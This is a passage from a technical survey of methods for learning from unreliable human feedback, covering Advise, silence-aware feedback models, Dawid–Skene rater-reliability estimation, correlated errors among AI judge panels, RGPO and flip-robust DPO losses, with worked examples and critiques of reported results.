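The estimate in Advise depends only on the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. Three "right" labels and no "wrong" ones give 0.985, and so do 53 "right" and 50 "wrong". That is correct if $C$ is 0.8, but a trainer who is right 80% of the time would almost never split 103 labels so evenly. The second record is therefore strong evidence that the assumed value of $C$ is wrong, but Advise does not use this evidence because it treats $C$ as known.

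Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) point out in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* that the formula gives every move a prior probability of 0.5 of being the best. If an agent can go in four directions and only one is best, those priors add up to 2 instead of 1. For this case Griffith and colleagues use a second formula, which gives each move $a$ a weight of $C^{\Delta_a}(1-C)^{\sum_{j\neq a}\Delta_j}$ and rescales the weights to sum to 1. With $C = 0.8$, if one move has a surplus of three and the other three moves have no labels, the first move has a probability of 0.955.

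One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers objected that counting labels turns them into values. $\Delta$ is a number attached to a move, but it measures the strength of the evidence. If one move has a surplus of ten and another elsewhere in the game has a surplus of three, the agent is surer about the first, but that doesn't make the first move better.

### Adding the agent's own experience

The agent also learns from the game's score. Griffith and colleagues ran Advise alongside Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a bell-shaped distribution for the long-run score of each move in each situation. The agent samples from these distributions many times and counts how often each move has the highest value to estimate the probability that it is best. It then multiplies these probabilities by the ones from the trainer's labels and rescales the results to sum to 1.

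Suppose experience gives north a probability of 0.6, east 0.2, and south and west 0.1 each. The trainer, with $C$ = 0.8, has called east "right" once. East gets a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.2 each, so the combined probability is 0.5 for east and 0.375 for north. A second "right" raises east to 0.8. If experience had favoured north more strongly, east would have needed more "right" labels to overtake it.

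Multiplying is correct only if the two sources err independently given which move is best. That is plausible when trainers rely on their own knowledge of the game, but less plausible when they judge by the score the agent also sees. Bayesian Q-learning tends to become certain too soon. Griffith and colleagues tuned an extra setting by hand to compensate, so the balance between the two sources doesn't depend on $C$ alone.

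### Tests with simulated trainers

The tests used a Pac-Man game on a 5-by-5 grid, with two food pellets and a ghost, and a Frogger game on a 4-by-4 grid, with two cars and two water hazards. A win earned 500 points and a loss deducted 500. The trainer was a program with a hand-made list of the best move in every situation, so the researchers could set how often it gave feedback and how often that feedback was right.

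They compared Advise with three other ways of using the same labels. Reward shaping adds points to the game's score. Action biasing leaves the score alone but gives praised moves a bonus when the agent chooses, and the bonus fades over time. With control sharing, the agent sometimes picks its move from the feedback alone. The table shows each method's gain in total reward over 300 games, relative to an agent with no trainer and scaled to the maximum possible reward. A negative number means the agent earned less with feedback than without it.

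| Feedback | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every move, always correct | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 10% of moves, always correct | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 50% of moves, 80% correct | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
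| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Every move, 55% correct | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 |

When the trainer is right 55% of the time, a label has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, so Advise gives it very little weight. The other methods still treat labels as reliable, and in Pac-Man they do much worse than an agent with no trainer.

The comparison is a little unfair because Advise received the true value of $C$ while the other methods kept settings tuned for perfect feedback, so it mostly measures the benefit of knowing $C$. A test on a larger Frogger board, with 33,360 situations, is better evidence for Advise. Advise still helped there without any change, while the other methods had almost no effect at their old settings. The size of the game affects how large a bonus should be and how long it should last, but not how reliable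 the trainer is.

Advise keeps a separate count for every situation, so the agent learns nothing from a label in one situation about a nearly identical one. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces* (Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz) later trained a neural network to generalise the feedback. In simulations, their method matched or beat the alternatives on average.

### People as trainers

Researchers program a simulated trainer to make independent errors at a constant rate. Cederborg and colleagues had 26 people label the moves in videos of Pac-Man games, and assumed a $C$ of 0.7. On one board, the agent averaged 354 points with no trainer, 372 with a simulated trainer's labels and 413 with people's labels. The simulated trainer did worse than people because it based its labels on only one way to win and marked other good moves wrong, while people recognised several ways to win.

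Cederborg and colleagues concede that people's errors are not independent, since someone who misjudges a move once will probably misjudge it again. If a trainer wrongly believes that a good move is a blunder and says so three times, Advise with $C$ = 0.8 reaches odds of 64 to 1 against the move, although the second and third labels share the first one's bias and add almost no evidence.

$C$ is also unlikely to be constant, since some moves are easier to judge than others. A single value of 0.8 gives too little weight to labels on easy moves and too much to labels on hard ones. Griffith and colleagues left estimating $C$ during learning to later work. The Dawid–Skene model makes this kind of estimate for groups of raters.

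### Learning from silence

Advise ignores moves the trainer doesn't comment on, which made up 30% of moves in Cederborg and colleagues' study. But when a trainer praises good moves and lets mistakes pass, silence is evidence that a move was a mistake.

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, model this with two more probabilities. Let $\mu_+$ be the chance that the trainer stays silent after judging a move right, and $\mu_-$ the chance after judging it wrong. The likelihood ratio of silence is then

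$$\frac{C\mu_+ + (1-C)\mu_-}{(1-C)\mu_+ + C\mu_-}.$$

If silence is equally likely after right and wrong moves, its likelihood ratio is 1, and ignoring it, as Advise does, is correct. Suppose instead that a trainer with $C$ = 0.8 stays silent after 10% of apparently right moves and 90% of apparently wrong ones. The ratio is then 0.26/0.74, or about 0.35, so silence is nearly three times as likely after a wrong move as after a right one and counts as evidence against the move. If the two percentages are swapped, silence is equally strong evidence in favour of the move.

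Loftin and colleagues studied trainers' habits by asking volunteers to teach an animated dog to chase rats. In 125 of 227 sessions, the trainer mostly rewarded correct moves and ignored mistakes. In 93, the trainer usually responded to both, and in 6 the trainer relied mainly on punishment. The researchers had recruited dog trainers, who often learn to work with rewards alone. Responding to both was far more common among paid online workers, so the meaning of silence depends on the trainer.

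The I-SABL algorithm infers what each trainer's silence means. Where explicit labels have already made the correct move fairly clear, it checks whether the trainer's silence tends to follow right or wrong moves, then interprets silence the same way in other situations. The agent learned the whole task in 50% of sessions with I-SABL, against 23% with a version that treated silence as uninformative. Nearly all the participants in this comparison had experience training dogs, which favours a method that learns from silence.

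An agent that assumes the opposite of its trainer's feedback habit does much worse than one that ignores silence. In a simulation with a trainer who mostly gave rewards, the agent needed about 65 steps to identify the task if it knew the trainer's habit, 69 if it inferred the habit, and 153 if it ignored silence. If it assumed the opposite habit, it failed in most runs.

Cederborg and colleagues found that reading silence as approval improved learning, even when they had told the trainers that silence would count as disapproval. This result may be weak evidence of what the trainers meant, because the videos showed better-than-random play, and labelling every move "good" also worked better than labelling every move "bad".

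### Feedback that depends on current behaviour

Advise also assumes that a trainer's feedback on an action doesn't depend on what the agent usually does. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this with online workers who trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden cells. In the first two rounds, each worker saw one of three dogs: a bad one that walked straight through the forbidden cells, an adequate one that took a safe detour, or a good one that took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour.

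On a scale from −50 to 50, people who had seen the bad dog rated its first step in that round +9.8 on average. The same step averaged −18.3 among those who had seen the adequate dog and −10.8 among those who had seen the good dog. The detour was never the best route, so by Advise's standard most people in the first group gave a false label, and their reliability on that step was below 0.5. They were rewarding an improvement rather than being careless, but Advise takes praise to mean that the move is the best one.

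MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback as an advantage, the value of a move minus the average value of the moves the agent currently tends to make. If three moves are worth 0, 5 and 10, the middle one has an advantage of about +5 for an agent that nearly always picks the worst and about −5 for one that nearly always picks the best. Their algorithm, COACH, makes a move more or less probable in proportion to the feedback. One of the researchers, an expert trainer, used it to teach a robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. The study didn't compare COACH with Advise.

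To use such labels as evidence about the best move, an agent would have to record how it was behaving when it received each one. A trainer who says "right" early in training may only mean "better than before", so the label is weak evidence that the move is best.

### When the assumed reliability is wrong

Griffith and colleagues also tested Advise with wrong values of $C$, using a trainer who was right 80% of the time and commented on half the moves. With $C$ set to 55%, Advise lost nearly all the benefit of the feedback. With $C$ set to 100%, it learned faster than with the true value. Griffith and colleagues recommend using the closest overestimate of $C$. This seems to contradict Ghosal and colleagues, who found that overestimating a person's sensitivity β is particularly harmful when inferring rewards.

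The two results concern different problems. As long as the assumed $C$ is above 0.5, its value doesn't change which move the labels favour, because the favoured move depends only on the surpluses. It does change how much weight the labels get relative to the agent's own experience. In these small games the favoured move was usually correct, so giving the labels extra weight helped. When feedback is rare, a single mistaken "wrong" can make an agent that overestimates $C$ abandon the best move, and the trainer can't correct that label until the agent tries the move again. Griffith and colleagues acknowledge that an overestimate can lead to a worse policy, especially when feedback is infrequent. Their recommendation is therefore a poor default outside their test conditions.

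*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines more generally how much an error in the model of a person distorts the reward that a learner infers. The learner works from demonstrations, watching what people do instead of receiving labels. The paper measures the model's error by its KL divergence from people's real behaviour, which is 0 when the model predicts every action with the right probability.

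The first theorem is a discouraging result for tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any dataset, one can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is very far from the one the learner infers. The example is contrived, though, because this person departs from the model only at the exact actions in the data.

The second, more hopeful result is that under a condition called log-concavity, the expected squared error in the reward's parameters is at most a constant times the average divergence. The condition rules out, for example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla but switches to vanilla when chocolate gets better.

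For a single label from a trainer who is right 80% of the time, the divergence is 0.03 if the learner assumes 70%, 0.14 if it assumes 55%, and 0.43 if it assumes 99%. If the learner assumes 100%, the divergence is infinite because mistakes have zero probability under the model. A bound of this kind then guarantees nothing, although Advise still did well with that assumption.

In Hong and colleagues' experiments with grid mazes and a lunar-landing game, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually as simulated people became more short-sighted or more mistaken about the physics. Ten real players tended to crash the lander because they misjudged gravity. The inferred reward improved steadily as the researchers moved the learner's model closer to how these players flew.

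This is reassuring when the model's errors are small, but leaving out a strong shared bias is a large error, and the bound then allows a large mistake in the reward. The proofs also assume that the data would identify a single reward if the model were right, so they don't address the ambiguities of sign and scale that affect ratings.

### A different β for each judgement

In May 2026, Horter and colleagues replaced the constant with a value of β for each judgement. A language model reads the question, the two answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability $D$ that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The method then sets

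$$\beta = \sigma\big(k(t - D)\big),$$

where $t$ is a threshold and $k$ controls how sharply β falls around it. In the larger of two tests, $k$ was 30 and $t$ was 0.4. A $D$ of 0.2 then gives a β of 0.998, and a $D$ of 0.6 gives 0.002, so in practice the formula switches most votes on or off.

That test used about 29,000 cases designed to trigger 29 biases, each with an unbiased answer and a biased one. The researchers generated the preferences themselves rather than collecting them from people, with three votes for the biased answer to every vote for the unbiased one. They then trained a reward model on these preferences and used it to fine-tune a small language model. With the new method, the language model chose the unbiased answer on 67.6% of held-out questions, compared with 42.4% before fine-tuning. With a fixed β, it chose the unbiased answer about 2% of the time, whichever value they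 tried. This is expected because a fixed β only sets the units of reward. In the smaller test, which had only 21 test questions, the figures were 49% with the new method and 9–10% with a fixed β.

Lowering β can't reverse a vote, but the model could still learn the minority's answer because β depended on which answer the rater chose. The three biased votes counted for almost nothing, while the one unbiased vote kept its full weight. When β instead depended only on whether the question was likely to trigger a bias, it weakened all four votes equally, and accuracy on the smaller dataset fell to 9.4%, about the same as with no adjustment.

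A β that depends on the vote no longer measures the rater's sensitivity. Suppose the unbiased answer is better by 1. A vote for it, which gets a β of 1, has a probability of 0.73, and a vote for the other answer, which gets a β of 0, has a probability of 0.5. These add up to 1.23 instead of 1, so no rater could behave this way. The learner can also predict, before anyone votes, that it will either move towards the answer the language model classifies as unbiased or stay where it is. Much of the evidence therefore comes from the language model's classification of the answers.

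That opinion can still be useful. In the larger test, the language model identified the more biased answer 82% of the time, after the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the types it tended to get backwards. The benefit depended heavily on this accuracy. The method beat a fixed β by more than 80 percentage points on the 21 types of bias where the model was over 85% accurate, but gained at most one point on the four where it was below 55%. It would be clearer to treat the language model as a second rater with its own error rate and multiply its likelihood ratio by the human rater's.

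## The Dawid–Skene model for several raters of unknown reliability

To multiply the likelihood ratios of several raters, a learner needs each rater's error rate, which usually nobody has measured. The same problem arises in medicine when several doctors assess the same patients and disagree, and no later test shows who was right. One could count each doctor's mistakes given the patients' true conditions, or work out the most probable conditions given the doctors' error rates. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate both together without knowing either in advance.

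### Hidden labels and tables of errors

In this model, each patient $i$ has an unobserved true label $T_i$, which is one of $K$ categories. The class frequency $f_t$ is the share of patients whose true label is $t$. Each doctor $j$ has a table of error rates, in which $R_j(k\mid t)$ is the probability that the doctor answers $k$ when the true label is $t$. The user's guide to Stan, a statistical programming language, notes that diagnostic tests can replace the doctors and that the model extends easily to raters who skip some items.

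A table can show that a rater makes some errors more often than others, which a single reliability can't. Suppose a cautious doctor calls 30% of severe cases moderate but only 2% of moderate cases severe. This doctor's answer of "severe" has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.02 = 35 in favour of a severe case, while "moderate" has a ratio of only 0.98/0.3, or about 3.3, in favour of a moderate one.

The central assumption is that the doctors err independently once the true label is fixed. The probability of all the answers $y_{ij}$ about patient $i$ is then

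$$P(y_i) = \sum_t f_t \prod_j R_j(y_{ij}\mid t),$$

and the aim is to find the frequencies and tables that make the recorded answers as probable as possible.

### Estimating labels and errors in turn

The expectation–maximisation algorithm (EM) starts with a guess at the labels, such as the share of votes for each one. Let $g_i(t)$ be the current probability that item $i$ has the label $t$. The algorithm treats these guesses as data and estimates the tables and frequencies by counting:

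$$R_j(k\mid t) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_{ij}=k} g_i(t)}{\sum_i g_i(t)}, \qquad f_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i g_i(t).$$

The sums for $R_j$ cover only the items that rater $j$ judged. A patient with a 70% chance of being a severe case counts as 0.7 of a severe case. The algorithm then uses the new tables to re-estimate the labels by Bayes' rule:

$$g_i(t) = \frac{f_t \prod_j R_j(y_{ij}\mid t)}{\sum_s f_s \prod_j R_j(y_{ij}\mid s)}.$$

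This is Pearl's rule with a separate likelihood ratio for each rater. The algorithm, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", repeats its two steps until the estimates stop changing. Whenever the estimate of a rater changes, all of that rater's past votes get new weights, an idea that Abram Demski's proposal takes much further. No round can make the recorded answers less probable, but the algorithm may stop at a solution that is better than those close to it but not the best overall.

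For a small example, suppose three raters compare pairs of answers. Their reliabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and A and B are equally likely to be better. The good rater votes for A and the two weak ones vote for B. The odds in favour of A are

$$\frac{9}{1.5 \times 1.5} = 4,$$

so A has a probability of 0.8, although a majority vote picks B. It would take six weak raters voting together to outweigh the good one. Over many comparisons, the majority of these three raters is right 79% of the time, which is worse than the good rater alone.

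That calculation used the true reliabilities. To see whether EM can find them from the votes, we run it on the counts we would expect in 100 comparisons: all three raters agree 34 times, the good rater is outvoted 18 times, and each weak rater is outvoted 24 times. We start from the majority vote and use a single reliability per rater to keep the arithmetic short. The table shows each step of EM, and its last column is the probability that the good rater is right when outvoted.

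| Round | Good rater's reliability | Each weak rater's reliability | Good rater right when outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Limit | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

At first the good rater looks only slightly better than the others. The algorithm therefore gives that rater's votes more weight, which changes the estimated labels and makes the weak raters look worse. By round 5, the estimated label follows the good rater even when the other two both disagree. Convergence is still slow, because the estimates need hundreds of rounds to get close to 0.9 and 0.6.

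### Why agreement can reveal reliability

It may seem suspicious that votes alone can reveal who is right. The information comes from how often each pair of raters agrees. Define a rater's edge as $a = 2r - 1$, where $r$ is the reliability, so that a coin-tosser has an edge of 0 and a perfect rater an edge of 1. If two raters err independently, and each is equally reliable whichever answer is better, then

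$$2 \times (\text{agreement rate}) - 1 = a_1 a_2.$$

In the example, the good rater agrees with each weak rater 58% of the time, and the weak raters agree with each other 52% of the time. The pairwise products of their edges are therefore 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives the square of the good rater's edge, 0.64, so the edge is 0.8 and the reliability is 0.9.

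Two raters give only one agreement rate, which isn't enough to determine both of their accuracies. Adding a third rater who answers by coin toss doesn't help, because that rater agrees with each of the others half the time, however accurate they are.

Even with three useful raters, the edges could all be negative. Reliabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 produce the same agreement rates as the first solution, with every true label reversed. This is the same sign ambiguity as for β. Starting from the majority vote steers EM towards the first solution. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026), which combines the scores of several AI judges, resolves the ambiguity by requiring every judge's sensitivity to be positive.

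The calculation also needs many items that the same raters have judged. With only 100 comparisons, chance typically moves an agreement rate by about five percentage points. The weak raters' 52% could easily have been 47%, and the formula for the good rater's edge would then take the square root of a negative number. Full tables need even more data, because a five-point scale has 25 entries per rater. Ahn tested this with five AI judges that scored 1,600 news summaries. On the full set, Dawid–Skene's combined scores had a rank correlation of 0.555 with human ratings, compared with 0.521 for a plain average. On random samples of 50 summaries, nearly all of that advantage disappeared, with correlations of 0.529 and 0.526. AGORA, which estimates five numbers per judge instead of 25, stayed at 0.550.

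### Hard items

Raters can make the same errors without influencing each other, because some items are hard. Suppose every rater is right 95% of the time on easy comparisons and 55% on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Their average reliability is 75%, but any two raters agree 70.5% of the time, which gives a reliability of 82% in the edge calculation. This estimate is too high because the calculation treats the extra agreement on easy items as evidence of skill.

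GLAD, a 2009 model by Jacob Whitehill and colleagues, adds an easiness parameter for each item. The chance that a rater answers correctly is $\sigma(a_j d_i)$, where $a_j$ is now the rater's ability and $d_i$ is the item's easiness. As $d_i$ approaches 0, even an able rater does little better than guessing, so a mistake on a hard item barely lowers the rater's estimated ability. In Ahn's test, GLAD scored higher than Dawid–Skene on samples of 50 summaries (0.543 against 0.529) but lower on the full set (0.545 against 0.555). GLAD also estimates fewer parameters per rater, so its advantage on small samples may have little to do with modeling difficulty.

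### Copied errors and panels of AI judges

Suppose the two weak raters from the example secretly submit the same answers. They now agree with each other 100% of the time, and each still agrees with the good rater 58% of the time. The edge calculation gives both copiers a reliability of 1 and the good rater a reliability of 0.58. This is worse than a majority vote, which counts the copied opinion twice but doesn't assign it a reliability of 1.

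Panels of AI judges provide a test of this weakness, because developers increasingly use several language models to rate outputs and combine their votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, ran Dawid–Skene on nine models from seven families. Three of the four datasets (MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI) test how well a reader can reason from short texts, for example whether one sentence follows from another. The majority answer of 100 people served as the truth. The fourth, RewardBench, consists of preference pairs with known answers. Each test used 1,000 items:

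| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 70.7% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 77.6% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 89.5% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

To get the last column, Kohli measured each judge's table of errors against the known answers, with separate tables for easy, medium and hard items. He then simulated a majority vote in which the judges erred independently, as Dawid–Skene assumes. On MNLI the simulation predicts 94% accuracy, which is 22 points too high, and differences in difficulty explain less than a tenth of that gap. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such case.

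Kohli summarises the overlap as an effective number of judges,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote. That goes too far, since $n_{\text{eff}}$ describes how much an average of the votes varies, not the best accuracy that some combination of them could reach. On SNLI, one judge beat the panel by 6.5 points, so a better weighting clearly existed. Dawid–Skene is supposed to find such a judge without an answer key, and here it couldn't. One caveat is that many of the reasoning items are ambiguous, so an "error" may sometimes be a defensible reading that most people didn't choose.

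More accurate judges still make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 preference pairs. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula above, the three count as 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from smaller models were much less accurate, but their errors were less correlated, and they counted as about 3.5 independent judges.

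A single correlation can also hide the pattern of errors. Hossain and colleagues found that when some judges share a weakness, the panel's average correlation can fall even as its majority vote becomes less reliable. They recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to measure shared errors and choose a voting method. On eight outside datasets, their selection procedure chose a plain majority vote every time. The trusted answers matter more here than the choice of procedure, because we can't tell a shared mistake from a correct consensus using votes alone.

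### A sensitivity for each rater

For preference data, the Bradley–Terry model already includes difficulty, because a comparison is hard when the two rewards are close. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, give each rater $j$ a separate sensitivity:

$$P(\text{rater } j \text{ prefers A}) = \sigma\big(\beta_j (r_A - r_B)\big).$$

The learner keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions and updates it by Bayes' rule after each vote. It also chooses whom to ask, and the rater with the highest β is not always the best choice. A near-perfect rater picks the better answer whether it is better by 0.5 or by 2. A rater with a β of 1 picks it 62% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second, so the learner can estimate the size of the gap from how often that rater makes mistakes.

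In simulations with 21 raters and a restaurant recommender, Barnett and colleagues' learner, which chose the rater whose vote should most improve its estimates, beat one that always chose the most sensitive rater. It typically started with sensitive raters to determine which restaurants were better, then moved to less sensitive ones to estimate by how much. Votes can reveal the size of the gap in this way only if mistakes become rarer as the gap grows, as the formula assumes. A rater who misclicks 20% of the time regardless of the gap provides no information about its size.

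Barnett and colleagues assume that the learner knows each β. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, estimate it from repeated votes on one pair whose better option is known. If a rater picks the better option with probability $P$, then

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_j (r_A - r_B).$$

A rater who is right 88% of the time scores about 2, and one who is right 62% of the time scores about 0.5, so the first is four times as sensitive. The learner can't recover the absolute values from the votes unless it knows the reward gap. In 100 simulations with true sensitivities of 0.01 and 1, the estimates had a mean squared error of 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. That is small enough to tell these two raters apart but too large to separate similar ones. People are harder to measure than simulated raters, because someone who sees the same pair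 again may remember their first answer.

### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, July 2026) brings the full Dawid–Skene model into language-model training. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), gives each comparison one of three hidden labels: A is better, B is better, or a tie. It runs the EM steps above, takes the most probable label for each comparison, and drops the ties. A rater's reliability score $q_j$ is their probability of answering correctly, averaged over the three labels.

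RGPO then gives each remaining comparison a weight. It adds up the reliability scores of the raters on each side, ignoring votes for a tie, and divides by the total to get two shares. The entropy $H$ of these shares is 1 for an even split and 0 for a unanimous vote. The weight is

$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\tanh\frac{1-H}{\lambda}\right),$$

with $\lambda$ set to 1 by default. This number multiplies the DPO loss for that comparison, so it shortens the training step without changing its direction.

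The differences in weight are modest. With five equally reliable raters, a unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88, a 4–1 vote 0.64, and a 3–2 vote 0.51. An even split would get 0.50, so the most disputed pair still has more than half the influence of a unanimous one.

The weights also fit poorly with the EM step. When a rater with reliability 0.9 disagrees with two raters with reliability 0.6, EM gives the better rater's answer a probability of 0.8. The weighting formula adds the reliability scores instead of multiplying likelihood ratios, so it gives that answer a share of only 0.9/2.1, or 43%. RGPO would therefore train on the better rater's answer, but with a weight of 0.51, as if the vote had been almost even.

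Huang and colleagues trained on MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, and on 11,824 comparisons from HelpSteer2. They added RGPO to DPO and to two of its variants, SimPO and IPO, and used two small language models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The baselines trained on an equally weighted vote. Two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for answer length) and Arena-Hard, measured how often an automatic judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model. A selection of the win rates, in per cent:

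| Data, model and loss | AlpacaEval 2, baseline | With RGPO | Arena-Hard, baseline | With RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, Llama, DPO | 35.55 | 38.30 | 43.7 | 46.6 |
| MultiPref, Qwen, DPO | 50.82 | 51.95 | 78.2 | 77.1 |
| MultiPref, Qwen, SimPO | 73.09 | 80.05 | 82.8 | 85.2 |
| HelpSteer2, Llama, SimPO | 28.62 | 40.32 | 6.1 | 26.1 |

RGPO raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval score in all twelve combinations and the Arena-Hard score in ten. Many of the gains were small. The largest gain, in the last row, is partly a recovery from failed training, since the Llama model that Huang and colleagues started from already scored 36.9 on Arena-Hard.

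It is less clear that better estimates of reliability caused the gains. For Llama with DPO on MultiPref, the EM labels alone raised the AlpacaEval score from 35.55 to 37.48, while the weights alone raised it only to 35.77. But the EM step also removed many close calls from training, because it classified 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, up from 12% under the equal vote. Huang and colleagues found that RGPO did better than a filter based on raters' stated confidence, but that filter removed only 4% of individual votes. A fairer comparison would drop as many pairs as RGPO did, choosing those with the closest raw votes. The paper also credits RGPO's cleaner signal for a 19% cut in training time, but RGPO had 19% fewer pairs to train on.

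HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so RGPO treats the first rating listed for every pair as one rater's work, the second as another's, and so on, which creates six stand-ins. If the order were random, each stand-in would be a mixture of many people, and all six would look about equally reliable. Their scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that the positions carry useful information. The positions may carry information, but it isn't necessarily about the raters' skill. For example, if a company asked for extra ratings only on disputed pairs, the later positions would look unreliable because they contained the hardest comparisons.

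Even when the data identify each rater, a rater who gets ambiguous comparisons can look unreliable. Huang and colleagues write that their model doesn't unfairly penalize these raters, but it has no term for difficulty. They also found that most MultiPref raters with scores below 0.4 had judged very few pairs, so a low score there often reflects a lack of data.

### Consistent minorities

Dawid–Skene measures how well a rater predicts the label that best explains everyone's votes, so it can treat a difference in taste as a high error rate. Suppose accuracy decides half the comparisons and tone decides the other half. All ten raters choose the more accurate answer, but on tone seven prefer a warm answer and three a brief one. The best-fitting labels match the seven raters' votes throughout, so those raters get a reliability of 1 and the other three get 0.5. The model then gives the three raters'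 votes no weight, even on accuracy, where they are always right. A majority vote would also overrule them on tone, but it would still count their votes on accuracy. If tone decided more than half the comparisons, their reliability would fall below 0.5, and the model would treat their votes as evidence for the opposite answer.

Huang and colleagues reply that the hidden preference is a statistical summary of conflicting votes and needn't be an objectively correct answer. That position is coherent, but "reliability" then means agreement with the consensus, and low agreement is no longer a reason to call a rater careless. Yet in the same paper they describe less reliable raters as possibly "noisy or adversarial", which only makes sense if a correct answer exists.

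A better defence is that the votes contain signs of the problem. Any two of three careless raters with a reliability of 0.5 would agree about half the time, while the three who like brevity always agree. A developer who checks for this can see that the independence assumption has failed and fit separate labels for each group. The developer can't tell from this pattern whether the three share a taste or a mistake, so someone still has to look at what they chose.

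Defenders can also limit the model to questions that have a correct answer, and leave matters of taste to methods that train on the full distribution of votes. Or they can estimate reliability from check questions with known answers. The three raters in the example would answer these correctly and so keep their influence. Freedman and colleagues' own model assumes that all raters share one set of values. They warn that estimates of sensitivity may correlate with education or cultural background, and that a learner that chooses its raters may then stop asking some groups. They suggest auditing the estimates for demographic bias and setting fairness limits on how the learner distributes its questions.

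## Correcting the training loss when preference labels may be flipped

Many preference datasets hold one label per comparison and don't record who gave it, so a developer who suspects errors can't use agreement between raters to estimate each rater's reliability. The developer instead has to use a single flip rate for the whole dataset, ε, the probability that a recorded preference is the reverse of the correct one. Three common ways to build ε into the training loss have similar formulas but treat the same label as different kinds of evidence.

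In the formulas, Δ is the model's score for the recorded winner minus its score for the recorded loser, and $\ell(\Delta) = -\log\sigma(\Delta)$ is the ordinary loss. Δ is negative when the model scores the recorded loser higher. The examples use a flip rate of 20%, so each label is as reliable as a vote from a rater who is right 80% of the time.

### A soft target

Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, trains on both directions of each pair at once and gives the recorded one more weight:

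$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta).$$

The slope of this loss is $\sigma(\Delta) - (1-\varepsilon)$, so the loss is smallest where $\sigma(\Delta) = 1-\varepsilon$. At a flip rate of 20%, the minimum is at a predicted probability of 0.8, or a margin of $\ln 4$, about 1.39. If the predicted probability is higher than that, training narrows the margin.

The flip rate has become a soft label that sets the final probability, as Jeffrey's rule does. Even a hundred independent labels for A leave the probability of A at 0.8. When labels conflict, the loss averages their targets, whereas under Jeffrey's rule the last label would overwrite the others.

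### A noisy channel

Another approach is to model how the label came about. Either the correct preference was for the recorded winner and nothing went wrong, or it was for the other answer and an error reversed it. Adding the probabilities of these two routes gives the noisy-channel loss:

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

This loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so it has no target at 0.8. It is an ordinary likelihood, and evidence accumulates as it does under Pearl's rule. If the learner is deciding whether A or B is far better, each label for A has a likelihood ratio of $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon = 4$. A single label can never have a higher ratio, however wide the gap. Under the plain Bradley–Terry model, the ratio can reach the thousands.

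As with the ordinary loss, repeated training on one label would keep widening the margin unless a prior, early stopping or the other comparisons limited it.

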